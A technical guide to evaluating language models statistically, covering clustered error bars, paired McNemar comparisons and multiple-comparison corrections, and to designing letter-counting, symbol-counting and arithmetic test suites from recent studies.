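Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the clustered formula to real results from Anthropic models.

| Test set | Questions | Clusters | Simple standard error | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| MGSM (maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |

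For DROP, the simple formula makes the interval only a third as wide as it should be. How much information clustering removes depends on the size of the clusters and on the correlation *r* between items within a cluster. With *m* items per cluster, *n* items give about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If *r* is 0.3, then 200 items from 40 templates are equivalent to about 91 independent items, and 200 items from 4 templates to only about 13. Adding templates therefore helps more than adding items per template. Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered formula is itself unreliable on small sets, so it does not solve the problem for a category with four templates.

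For measures with no simple formula, the tester can bootstrap whole clusters instead of single items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases, keeping all versions of a question together. An item and its matched control also belong in one cluster.

Whether a template matters in this way depends on the claim. A thousand random sums worded "What is A + B?" are independent evidence about sums in that wording, but weak evidence about sums in a story. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a test's fixed questions from accuracy on the larger population of questions like them. Accuracy on the larger population needs a wider interval, and two models can differ clearly on the fixed questions but not on that population.

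Adding items doesn't reduce errors that affect all of them, such as bias in a model used as a grader. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring the choice of grader and the wording of its prompt made standard errors 53% to 70% too small.

### What repeated runs add

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repeated runs reduce only prediction noise. For example, three runs of 50 questions produce 150 answers but still cover only 50 questions.

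Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Running each question three times narrows the confidence interval by about 25%, while asking three times as many questions narrows it by 42%. Repeating the same questions, even an unlimited number of times, would narrow it by at most 42%.

The tester should average the runs of each question into one score and treat each question as one observation. The spread between run totals is the wrong margin of error because it leaves out data noise. A model that always repeats its answers would have a spread of zero, even on a test of ten questions. The spread is also unstable with few runs. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) ran 47 trick questions three times and got an ECE of 0.050 with a standard deviation of 0.049 for one setting. It rightly calls its estimates indicative.

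Running each question several times shows whether a model misses the same questions every time or errs unpredictably. A single run can't distinguish a model that always gets the same 80% of questions right from one that has an 80% chance on every question, because both score about 80%.

Repeated runs are still necessary with random sampling switched off. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains that rounding errors can change a model's answer depending on the hardware and on which other requests the model is processing at the same time. Miller also advises against reducing randomness just to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the behaviour under test.

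### Comparing two models on the same items

Items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. A paired comparison uses this by comparing the two models' results on each item. Here are invented results for two models on 200 counting questions, each about a different word.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 150 | 18 |
| **A wrong** | 6 | 26 |

Model A scores 84% and Model B 78%. Their Wilson intervals, 78% to 88% and 72% to 83%, overlap, so someone who ignored that both models answered the same items would attribute the difference to chance. McNemar's test (1947) uses only the 24 items that one model got right and the other got wrong. Model A was right on 18 of these and Model B on 6. If the models were equally good, each of these items would be equally likely to favor either model, and the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would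 be 0.023. This is the test's *p*-value, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free program for such comparisons, uses this exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. With 25 or more, a tester can compute (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the counts of the two kinds of disagreement, and call the difference significant if the result exceeds 3.84.

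The two accuracies alone don't determine whether the difference is significant. If only A had been right on 40 items and only B on 28, the scores would still be 84% and 78%, but the formula would give 12²/68 = 2.1, which is not significant. On very small sets, only a very large lead is significant. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items in which one method wins eight of nine disagreements. Its lead is 35 points, but the result is only just significant, with a *p*-value of 0.04.

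The number of items needed to detect a difference depends on how often the models disagree. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ*, Miller's formula reduces to roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 × share of items with disagreement/*δ*².

Detecting a 6-point difference between two models takes about 260 items if the models disagree on 12% of them, and about 740 if they disagree on 34%. Detecting a 3-point difference takes four times as many. A test with 50 items per category will therefore miss most differences this small, and a result that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equal.

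Averaging repeated runs helps more when comparing two models on the same items than when measuring a single model, because pairing removes much of the data noise. Wang estimates that on a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference falls from 11 points to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with pairing and averaging. McNemar's test requires one right-or-wrong result per item, so for averaged scores the tester computes the difference on each item and the standard error of the mean difference. The same method works for Brier scores.

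### Correcting for many comparisons

Comparing every pair of five models in five categories takes 50 tests, ten per category. Even if all the models were equally good, we would expect two or three of those tests to come out significant at the 0.05 level by chance, so the tester needs a stricter significance threshold.

The table applies three corrections to an invented comparison of two models in five categories, with counting taken from the example above.

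| Category | *p*-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Recency | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Counting | 0.023 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| Citation | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Arithmetic | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Without correction, four differences are significant. Bonferroni's method divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, and only the difference on reversal remains significant. Holm's method goes through the *p*-values from smallest to largest, dividing 0.05 by the number of tests remaining at each step, and stops at the first *p*-value above the threshold. With it, the differences on reversal and recency are both significant. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, and Holm's never finds fewer differences, so there is little reason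 to prefer Bonferroni's.

Benjamini and Hochberg's method is designed to meet a weaker standard, that on average no more than 5% of the differences it flags are false. It finds the last row where the *p*-value is within the limit and accepts every row up to and including that one, which here gives three categories. This works well when searching for differences to follow up, but Holm's method is better for claiming that one particular difference is real.

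The correction for multiple comparisons must cover every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the write-up. Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' published scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. Those three gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 points. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas could not pair the models' answers question by question, which would probably have confirmed more of the gaps. A tester can also limit the problem by naming a few main comparisons before the run and treating the rest as exploratory.

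*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), a set of character-level tasks, already reports bootstrap intervals and McNemar tests. After Bonferroni correction, 25 of the 197 differences between English and random text were significant.

### What a results table should contain

The counting comparison could appear like this:

| Category | Items (clusters) | A right | B right | A − B | Only A right / only B right | *p*, Holm-corrected for 5 tests |
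|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 200 (200) | 84% (78 to 88) | 78% (72 to 83) | 6 points (1 to 11) | 18 / 6 | 0.07 |

Readers can redo the test from the counts of disagreements. The interval for the difference excludes zero even though the corrected *p*-value is above 0.05, because only the *p*-value is corrected for multiple comparisons. The caption should explain this and give the total number of comparisons and the number of runs per item.

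The confidence measures from the previous section also need intervals for each category. Any reported ECE should include the average ECE of a simulated calibrated model for comparison, and any AUROC should include the number of wrong answers used to compute it.

The most useful addition is a file with one row per answer. Chandrahas's program requires only the item, model and score, with optional columns for category and run. For a suite that records confidence, the file should also include the template, the stated confidence, the full reply and whether the model declined or ran out of tokens. Readers can then recompute every figure, choose other bins or clusters, and run comparisons the tester left out.

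## Testing counting

"How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" became the best-known counting test because even the largest language models used to answer two instead of three. GPT-4 receives the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists variants of the word, such as "Strawberry" and "STRAWBERRY", that together use 22 different tokens, so a model has to learn the same spelling many times.

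By January 2026 many models had improved on the strawberry question, but Rabe and colleagues report that recent models still made mistakes on small variants of it. They give examples but no failure rate. Their experiment shows more clearly that a correct answer for strawberry is weak evidence that a model can count letters in general. They trained two small models on the same text and gave one extra information about the spelling of each token. The model with the spelling information answered "3" for strawberry, while the other answered "2". On 2,450 other letter counts, that first model was right only 27.4% of the time.

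The strawberry answer may also be in a model's training data, so a tester needs newly generated questions, including some with a different answer. "Blackberry" has two r's, so a model that has only learned to say "three" will get it wrong. Pairing words and letters at random from a large dictionary gives more than a million questions, far too many for people to have discussed each one on the web.

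### Three tasks to score separately

People use "counting" for at least three tasks, which need different items.

| | Letters in a word | Repeated symbols | Letter at a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample question | How many times does "e" occur in "greenhouse"? (3) | How many "a" are in this sequence? a, a, a, … | What is the seventh letter of "greenhouse"? (o) |
| Generator | Picks a ten-letter word and a letter | Writes one symbol *n* times, with commas between | Picks a ten-letter word and a position |
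| Answer key | A program counts the letter | *n* | A program reads off the letter |
| Difficulty setting | How often the letter occurs | *n* | The position |
| Matched control | The same word with spaces between its letters | The same symbols in lines of ten, each line with its own label | The same word with spaces between its letters |

The spaces make each letter visible to the model, and the line labels help it keep its place. If accuracy rises sharply on the controls, hidden letters or a lost place probably caused the errors. Spacing out a word also makes the input longer and less like ordinary text, an objection that *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) raises against earlier studies. If the model's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) is public, a tester can add an unspaced control word with the same length and correct answer but shorter tokens.

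Scores can vary widely between these tasks. Uzan and Pinter tested seven models, of which GPT-4o did best, on strings of 4 to 10 characters. On average, the models got 77% of letter counts right, but only 44% of questions about where a letter first occurs and 32% about where it last occurs. Larni and colleagues included a harder position task, which was to copy the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. With four worked examples in the prompt, the best model scored 6.75%. Under the same conditions, Qwen3.6-27B in reasoning mode gave the correct length of all 400 single words and strings.

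Letter counts are also easier to guess. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that always answers "1" can score well. Mistral 7B, the weakest model Uzan and Pinter tested, got 72% of letter counts right but only 16% of last positions, and its accuracy on letter counts fell steeply as the true count rose. Guessing low numbers would produce that pattern. A suite should therefore contain equal numbers of items with one, two, three and four occurrences, and report the score of a program that always gives the same answer.

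### Whether tokens cause the errors

The usual explanation for wrong letter counts is that tokens hide the letters. Uzan and Pinter tested this by correlating features of each word with whether the model answered correctly. A negative correlation means that accuracy falls as the feature increases, and zero means no linear relation.

| Feature | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| True count of the letter | −0.31 | −0.34 |
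| Word length | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| Letters per token | −0.14 | −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | 0.01 |

The number of tokens hardly mattered. But Larni and colleagues found that accuracy on English words fell steeply as the number of tokens increased. Without reasoning, accuracy dropped from 97.7% on words that form a single token to 46.2% on words of six tokens or more. With reasoning, it dropped from 100% to 75%.

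These results come from different tasks, since Larni and colleagues asked for a word's total length rather than the count of one letter. Words with more tokens tend to be longer, and in this task the correct answer is larger for longer words. The comparison didn't hold length fixed, so length alone could explain the fall. Uzan and Pinter also found that length matters. Their strings had at most ten characters, so few can have spanned six tokens, and a narrow range of token counts tends to produce a weak correlation.

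Larni and colleagues tested the token explanation better by comparing English words with random strings of the same length. The random strings split into more tokens, averaging 1.9 letters each instead of 3.2, but most models did better on them. Qwen3.5-9B gave the right length for 97% of random strings and 79% of English words. The problem may therefore be the number of letters in each token, and is not the number of tokens. Uzan and Pinter's figures support this weakly for letter counts and more clearly for letter positions, where GPT-4o did worse when the token containing the letter was longer (correlations of about −0.25). The studies disagree more about the size of the effect than about its direction.

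Random strings could also be easier for a reason unrelated to spelling, since unusual items may be easier to tell apart. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on counting the items in lists of 3 to 15, which doesn't require seeing individual letters. Every model did better on random strings than on common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though the random strings took about four times as many tokens.

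The training experiment by Rabe and colleagues is more direct, because both models had the same tokens and training text. Adding the spelling information raised accuracy on letter counts from 12.6% to 27.4%. A lack of spelling information is therefore one cause of the errors, at least in small models, but the model with this information still got nearly three quarters of the counts wrong.

Some errors arise after the model has worked out the number. When the models tested by Ait Hou and colleagues gave a wrong answer, a simple formula applied to their internal activations still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were usually too low, while Qwen2.5-32B often replaced an odd number with a nearby even one. In one comparison, Qwen counted every list of 10 items correctly but only 5% of lists of 11. A tester who tried only lists of 10, 12 and 14 would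 have missed the failure, so a test suite should cover every length in its range and record the wrong answers as well as the scores.

A tester can separate the explanations for errors in letter counts by comparing words made of long tokens with words made of short tokens, while keeping word length and the true count fixed.

### Stable Counting Capacity

A long run of one repeated symbol removes the spelling problem. In May 2026, Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, used such sequences to find the length at which a model loses count, which they call its Stable Counting Capacity. The test climbs an adaptive ladder, meaning that each result determines the next length:

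1. Start at a length of 32.
2. Draw 16 random lengths within 20% of it, from 26 to 38, and ask how many symbols each sequence contains. The model has no tools and must reply with a single number.
3. Average the sizes of the errors and divide by 32.
4. If the result is below 5%, try a longer length, roughly double the last. If not, try a length midway between the longest that passed and the shortest that failed, and repeat.
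5. Report the longest length that passes.

The random lengths stop a model from passing by giving a rough estimate. A model that always answered "32" would have an average error of about 10% and fail. But the 5% limit still allows inexact counting, since a model that was off by 9 on every sequence of about 200 symbols would pass.

*A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026), the revised version of the study, accepts only exact answers. It tests each length once, from 1 upward, and looks for the point that best separates mostly right answers from mostly wrong ones. A single mistake doesn't end the test, which matters because nearly every model gave some exact answers beyond its first mistake. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 symbols and the highest was 627.

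Accuracy collapsed suddenly, typically falling from above 80% to below 20% as the number of symbols increased by about a tenth of the model's capacity. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, this happened between 313 and 345 symbols. In the May version, wrong answers clustered at round numbers, most often 500, and Dai and Fan described the collapse as a switch from counting to guessing. The later data show that this is only partly right. Of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 47 errors beyond its capacity, 32 were exactly 100 too low, so in those cases the model had dropped a hundred but otherwise counted correctly.

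Capacity also depends on the text. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§), so a result means little unless the tester reports the symbol and the separator.

Reasoning mode made little difference to most models. Among the 77 models that could run with it on or off, the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

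| Model | Capacity without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

A single scan can differ from others of the same model by 20% to 30%, so the apparent losses for Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 may be chance. DeepSeek's gain is too large to be chance. Opus 5 lost count far earlier than Opus 4.6, so newer models are not always better at counting. The median capacity rose only from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026. The catalogue doesn't include GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, and the trend is too uneven to assume that they have a higher capacity.

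In the May version, Dai and Fan also examined the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google that first erred at 27 symbols and then began repeating answers such as 60 and 100. While the model counted correctly, its activations moved steadily along one direction as the count rose. They stopped doing so at the length where the answers went wrong.

To test whether the model used these activations, the researchers replaced some of them with activations from a run with a different count. Two replacements changed the answer: those at the symbols in the middle layers and those at the last token before the answer in the late layers. The model therefore seems to build up a count along the sequence and pass it to the last token before the answer. Moving the activations only along the count direction did not reliably correct failed counts, so that direction is not the whole mechanism.

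The May version likened this to running out of fingers to count on. The revised version, however, found that in six other open models, a weakened signal of the count remained in the early layers when the count exceeded the model's capacity, though it no longer produced an exact answer. In one of the six, the signal was barely detectable.

### Whether losing count means failing to follow rules

Dai and Fan concluded in May that all models are "incapable of stably executing simple learned rules". One objection is that a model could write code or number the items instead of counting internally.

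The models took the tests without tools, so the results don't show how well they can count with code. If a program can read the sequence from a file, one line of code counts it at any length. If the model has to retype the sequence into the program, it can miscopy it. In the revised study, Claude Sonnet 5 copied sequences exactly up to 448 symbols and Gemini 3.7 Flash up to 420. Even with retyping, code would therefore help Sonnet 5 a great deal, since it can count only to about 90 without code, but it would add little for Gemini, which can already count to about 350.

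Numbering the items can fail because nothing distinguishes the 57th "a" from the 58th. Dai and Fan examined 697 reasoning texts that ended in a wrong answer. In 247 of them, the model wrote out its own copy of the sequence or a numbered list and counted that instead. Nothing in the original showed where to stop, and one model numbered up to 1,000 before writing that it still had to count the actual sequence.

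Models do much better when each step has a distinct label. Claude Sonnet 5 followed chains of about 300 links in which each word pointed to the next. GPT-5.6 Terra, which has a counting capacity of 115, applied a table of simple rules to 320 words in a row and was right 97% of the time. These models can follow a simple rule for hundreds of steps, which contradicts May's conclusion.

The revised version replaces it with a narrower hypothesis, that counting measures how well a model keeps track of something that changes at every step and is not recorded in the text. In support of this, capacity correlates with the length of the tasks that models can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. The correlation was 0.74 after accounting for general ability, but it is based on only 24 models. Dai and Fan say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks.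 A suite should therefore report the result as the ability to count identical symbols without tools, and also test the same sequences with tools if users will have them.

### Recording confidence where accuracy collapses

The studies above asked only for an answer, so they don't show what probability the models would have stated. Their evidence about internal confidence is mixed. On a list of eleven items, Ait Hou and colleagues made Qwen2.5-32B begin its answer with "1", then read the probabilities of the next digit. The model gave 0.885 to "2" and 0.111 to the correct "1". Checking whether repeated samples agree would not have exposed this error, since about nine in ten samples that began with "1" would have continued to "12".

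In Gemma 3, the correct answer's margin over other answers shrank as the sequence approached the model's capacity, and sometimes became negative. To measure the model's confidence, a tester also needs the probability of the answer it actually gave, because the margin can shrink even when the model is confident. For example, when the correct answer is 87, the model could stop preferring it because it has become nearly certain of 100.

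A model's remarks about checking its work don't reliably show whether its count is right. One model that Dai and Fan tested wrote that it had checked its count of 36 several times, but there were 37 symbols. Another stopped tallying at 93 and answered 198, which was correct.

To check whether confidence falls where accuracy collapses, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. Find the model's capacity in a pilot, with the symbol, separator and reasoning effort fixed.
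2. Choose bands of length below, around and above it. Because accuracy can collapse within 10% of the capacity, the bands should be narrow.
3. Add other symbols to get enough items, since only one sequence of each length exists for a given symbol and separator. Each symbol needs its own pilot, and the bands should be percentages of that symbol's capacity.
4. Record the answer, the stated confidence, the token probability of the whole number if available, the agreement among ten runs, the number of reasoning tokens and whether the reply was cut off.
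5. Compare accuracy with mean confidence in each band.

In this invented result, the model states the same confidence for every answer within a band.

| Length as a share of capacity | Right, out of 50 | Stated confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–90% | 49 (98%) | 95% | −3 points |
| 95–105% | 25 (50%) | 94% | +44 points |
| 110–120% | 3 (6%) | 93% | +87 points |

Confidence falls by only 2 points while accuracy falls by 92. The AUROC over all 150 answers is high, at 0.91, only because the model states slightly less confidence on longer sequences, which it nearly always gets wrong. Within each band the AUROC is exactly 0.5, so in the middle band, where half the answers are right, the stated confidence doesn't help a user tell which ones are right. A tester should report the gap between confidence and accuracy for each band, and calculate the AUROC within the band where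 accuracy collapses.

Comparing each word with its spaced-out control is useful for questions about letters and positions. If spacing out the letters raises accuracy from 70% to 95% but confidence stays at 95%, the model's confidence doesn't reflect the difficulty that tokenization causes.

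## Testing arithmetic

Long addition and multiplication follow fixed written methods, so a tester can work out every intermediate step of a problem in advance and see where a wrong answer departs from those steps. To locate errors this way, the tester needs problems that differ in one feature at a time and a record of each full answer, including the wrong digits.

### Four features to vary

| Feature | Easier item | Harder item | What else changes |
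|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 314 + 251 = 565 | 314,205 + 251,670 = 565,875 | Number of tokens |
| Carries | 32 × 31 = 992 | 23 × 31 = 713 | Order of two digits |
| Steps | (4 + 3) × 2 = 14 | ((4 + 3) × 2 − 5) × 3 = 27 | Size of the running result |
| Parallel sub-results | 3 × 2 + 6 × 5 = 36 | 3 × 2 + 6 × 5 + 4 × 7 + 8 × 2 = 80 | Number of additions |

The last column shows which controls the tester needs. For parallel sub-results, a good control supplies the products and leaves only the addition, 6 + 30 + 28 + 16. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a very small model that got the single-digit products right but failed when it had to add as many as nine terms in one step. Without the control, its errors would look like multiplication errors.

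Digit count is easiest to isolate in addition. In multiplication, doubling the length of both numbers quadruples the number of single-digit products, from 9 for two three-digit numbers to 36 for two six-digit ones.

The features can also worsen each other's effects. Liu and Ran (2026), in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, combined four lengths of number with two to six operations in 2,000 word problems. They generated each expression with six-digit numbers, then swapped in shorter ones and kept the operators and brackets. A model rewrote the story each time, so the wording varied. Two recent models solved the problems in writing, with their reasoning modes off. Each figure is the number of correct answers out of 100.

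| | 3 digits, 2 operations | 6 digits, 2 operations | 3 digits, 6 operations | 6 digits, 6 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99 | 95 | 97 | 76 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99 | 73 | 87 | 21 |

If the two effects on Qwen multiplied, it would get about 64 right in the hardest group, but it got 21. A tester should therefore add some items that are hard in two ways after testing each feature separately.

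### Carries and close carries

In 40 × 22 = 880, no column of the long multiplication adds up to more than 9, so nothing carries. In 99 × 55 = 5,445, three columns carry. The units column is 9 × 5 = 45, which leaves 5 and carries 4. The tens column adds up to 45 + 45 + 4 = 94 and carries 9, and the hundreds column adds up to 45 + 9 = 54 and carries 5.

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, grouped multiplications by whether they had no carry columns, one or two, or more. Accuracy fell as carries increased for every size of number except the largest, three digits by four, which had too few items without carries to judge. But carrying isn't the only possible cause, because 99 × 55 also has bigger digits than 40 × 22 and no zero. The pair in the table, 32 × 31 and 23 × 31, is a fairer comparison because both multiplications use the same four digits.

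The number of carries is an imperfect way to set difficulty. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy generally fell as numbers got longer, but among numbers of the same length, it did not fall steadily as chains of carries got longer.

For addition, a better setting is the number of close carries, which are columns that total exactly 9 or 10. The sum 4,738 + 2,261 = 6,999 has three columns that total 9. Adding 1 to the second number makes all three carry, and the answer becomes 7,000. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on adding random numbers of 1 to 100 digits, with 100 sums at each length. The models often carried when a column came to 9 or failed to carry when it came to 10. They also misaligned the numbers, adding them as if one had shifted sideways. These two kinds of error accounted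 for 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's.

A program can detect both kinds of error. To detect misalignment, it shifts one number by up to ten places, adds again and checks whether the model's answer starts with the same six digits as the new sum. Separating the two kinds matters because they seem to have different causes. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's were misalignments. GPT-5 also did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits, so a length such as 31 leaves a shorter token at the end. A suite that tested only 30, 60 and 90 digits would overestimate GPT-5's accuracy.

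### What the wrong digits show

An October 2026 study by Bolton and colleagues shows how much information a pass rate leaves out. It tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one to three digits by four. The problems included every possible pair up to two digits by two and random samples of the larger sizes. The models had to complete a bare expression ending in "=" with at most ten tokens, which left no room for working.

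| Model | Right answers | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Parity means whether a digit is odd or even. If the right digit is 4, four of the nine wrong digits (0, 2, 6 and 8) are also even, so random errors would keep the parity 44.4% of the time. Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong and kept the parity in 92.7% of them. Its wrong answers were also close to the correct ones, with a mean relative error of 1.1%.

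This model therefore seems more reliable on the rough size of the answer, and on whether a digit is odd or even, than on the digit itself. In the two highest columns, however, 64% and 85% of the wrong digits were off by exactly one, as a missed or extra carry would produce. A pass rate of 56.4% does not show these patterns, because it would be the same if the wrong answers were random.

In the units column, 89.8% of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits had the right parity, but chance alone would give 79.1%. The chance rate is above 50% because a product is odd only if both numbers are odd, and the model's units digits were mostly even.

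The parity effect was weaker in the other two Qwen models and absent in Gemma and Llama. Gemma and Llama were wrong so often that they may have been guessing, which would hide any pattern. Nobody has yet altered the parity signal inside a model to see whether the answer changes, so the explanation is still a hypothesis. A tester should look for patterns in each model separately.

An explanation that works for addition also failed for multiplication. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that a model holds a slightly noisy estimate of the amount to carry, so errors are more common when that amount is close to a whole number. When Bolton and colleagues applied this explanation to Qwen3.5-2B's two-digit multiplications, it predicted the errors worse than a constant error rate would have.

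*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence for scoring digits separately. It found largely separate groups of artificial neurons for units, tens and hundreds in models that add three-digit numbers. In the paper's example, a model is solving 347 + 231 = 578. When the researchers replace the activity of its units group with activity from 261 + 512 = 773, the model answers 573. In Llama 3 8B, replacing the units group's activity changed the answer in this way about half the time. Since one digit can change without the others, a tester learns more from an error rate for each column than from a single overall rate.

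### The nine-factor algebra suite

Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a problem generator for *Beyond Accuracy: Diagnosing Algebraic Reasoning Failures in LLMs* (unrelated to the CheckList paper with the same main title). Its nine difficulty settings include nesting depth, the length of a chain of dependent steps, the number of digits and the number of parallel products. Each test varies one setting and keeps the other eight at their minimum. SymPy, a free computer algebra program, checks every answer, and the generator replaces any problem that SymPy can't solve within 12 seconds. The models had to solve each problem step by step and put the result on a final line.

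The main finding is that all seven models scored 100% on sums of up to 12 single-digit products, such as 6 × 7 + 5 × 3 + 8 × 4, but their accuracy collapsed between 20 and 30 products. Qwen3 235B has about thirty times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, yet both failed at the same point. The researchers conclude that the models have a "hard architectural constraint" on how many results they can hold at once, and that adding parameters will not remove it.

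The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. The models, which also included GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were old by April 2026, and the researchers did not test any with a reasoning mode on. Summing thirty products also takes 29 additions, so errors in addition could have caused the collapse. A shared test condition, such as an output limit that cut off long working, would also make every model fail at the same point.

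The number of problems per level is also uncertain. The paper gives it as 50 but reports scores of 17% and 67%, which are impossible with 50 problems but consistent with six. If a model gets none of six problems right, the Wilson interval for its accuracy still extends to 39%.

Results from a newer model also make a fixed limit of 30 unlikely. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro began to make errors only around 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970, which involves 81 products of non-zero digits. It used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models. The task is not quite the same, because long multiplication lets a model write down and add partial results as it goes. But the result suggests that the limit depends on how much a model writes down and how reliably it does so, as well as on its architecture.

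The suite's counting test has a useful control. The model adds the same number many times, as in 7 + 7 + 7 + …, and then solves a paired problem with the same result, written using powers, which leaves nothing to count. If it fails the first problem and passes the second, the researchers attribute the failure to counting. A closer control would be 300 × 7, which supplies the count and leaves the same multiplication.

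Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100% even with 300 terms, apparently by turning the sum into a multiplication, while Llama 3 8B failed from 25 terms onward. However, the suite accepts answers within 0.5% of the correct one, so a model that counted 299 terms instead of 300 would pass with an error of 0.33%.

### Exact answers and close ones

With its 0.5% tolerance, the suite tests approximate arithmetic. GPT-4o Mini scores 100% on products of two eight-digit numbers. The curves that Balter and colleagues fitted to results scored on exact answers imply that the larger GPT-4o gets about 18% of products of two four-digit numbers right, and almost none at eight digits. The tolerance probably explains most of the difference, since an accepted answer may have only its first two or three digits right.

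Exact scoring shows whether an answer is good enough for an invoice, while scoring with a tolerance shows whether it is good enough for an estimate. The share of correct digits shows how much of the procedure worked. These scores can rank models differently. On tasks with longer numbers in Ni's *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 gave more exact answers than GPT-5.4 (50.0% to 40.2%), but GPT-5.4 got more digits right (65.2% to 62.0%).

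Measured calibration also depends on whether the tester requires exact answers or allows a tolerance. If a model states 95% confidence for every product and gets 60% exactly right and another 30% within 1%, it is overconfident by 35 points under exact scoring and by 5 points with the tolerance. The tester should therefore ask for the probability that "every digit is right" or that "the answer is within 1%", to match the scoring rule. The share of right digits can't serve as the outcome, because a stated probability refers to an answer being right or wrong.

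High confidence in a wrong exact figure should not be excused just because the figure is close. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested GPT-5.2 on every product in order of size, asking for only the number. The model made no errors up to 126 × 126, then answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, when the correct answer is 10,414. A user who checks the size of the answer, or its last digit, will not notice the error. Because it is harder to catch than a wild guess, the user relies more on the model's confidence to detect it.

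Sato's measure, the largest size below which a model makes no errors, also reveals errors that a high average hides. Qwen2.5-72B got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but made its first error at size 43. The measure is unstable because it depends on a single error, which can change with the prompt. For Qwen2.5-14B, it ranged from 26 to 43 across five prompts.

### Reasoning, code and newer models

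According to Patil and colleagues, Dziri and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 answered 59% of three-digit multiplications correctly but only 4% of four-digit ones. By April 2026, the drop in accuracy came with numbers about one digit longer. Balter and colleagues fitted curves showing how the rate of exact answers changes with arithmetic load, which is the total number of digits in the two factors times the number of those digits that are not zero. The table applies their formulas to numbers without zeros.

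| Digits | Load | GPT-4o | Grok 4.20 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 36 | 91% | 98% | 99% |
| 3 × 4 | 49 | 64% | 92% | 96% |
| 4 × 4 | 64 | 18% | 67% | 68% |
| 5 × 5 | 100 | 0% | 3% | 1% |

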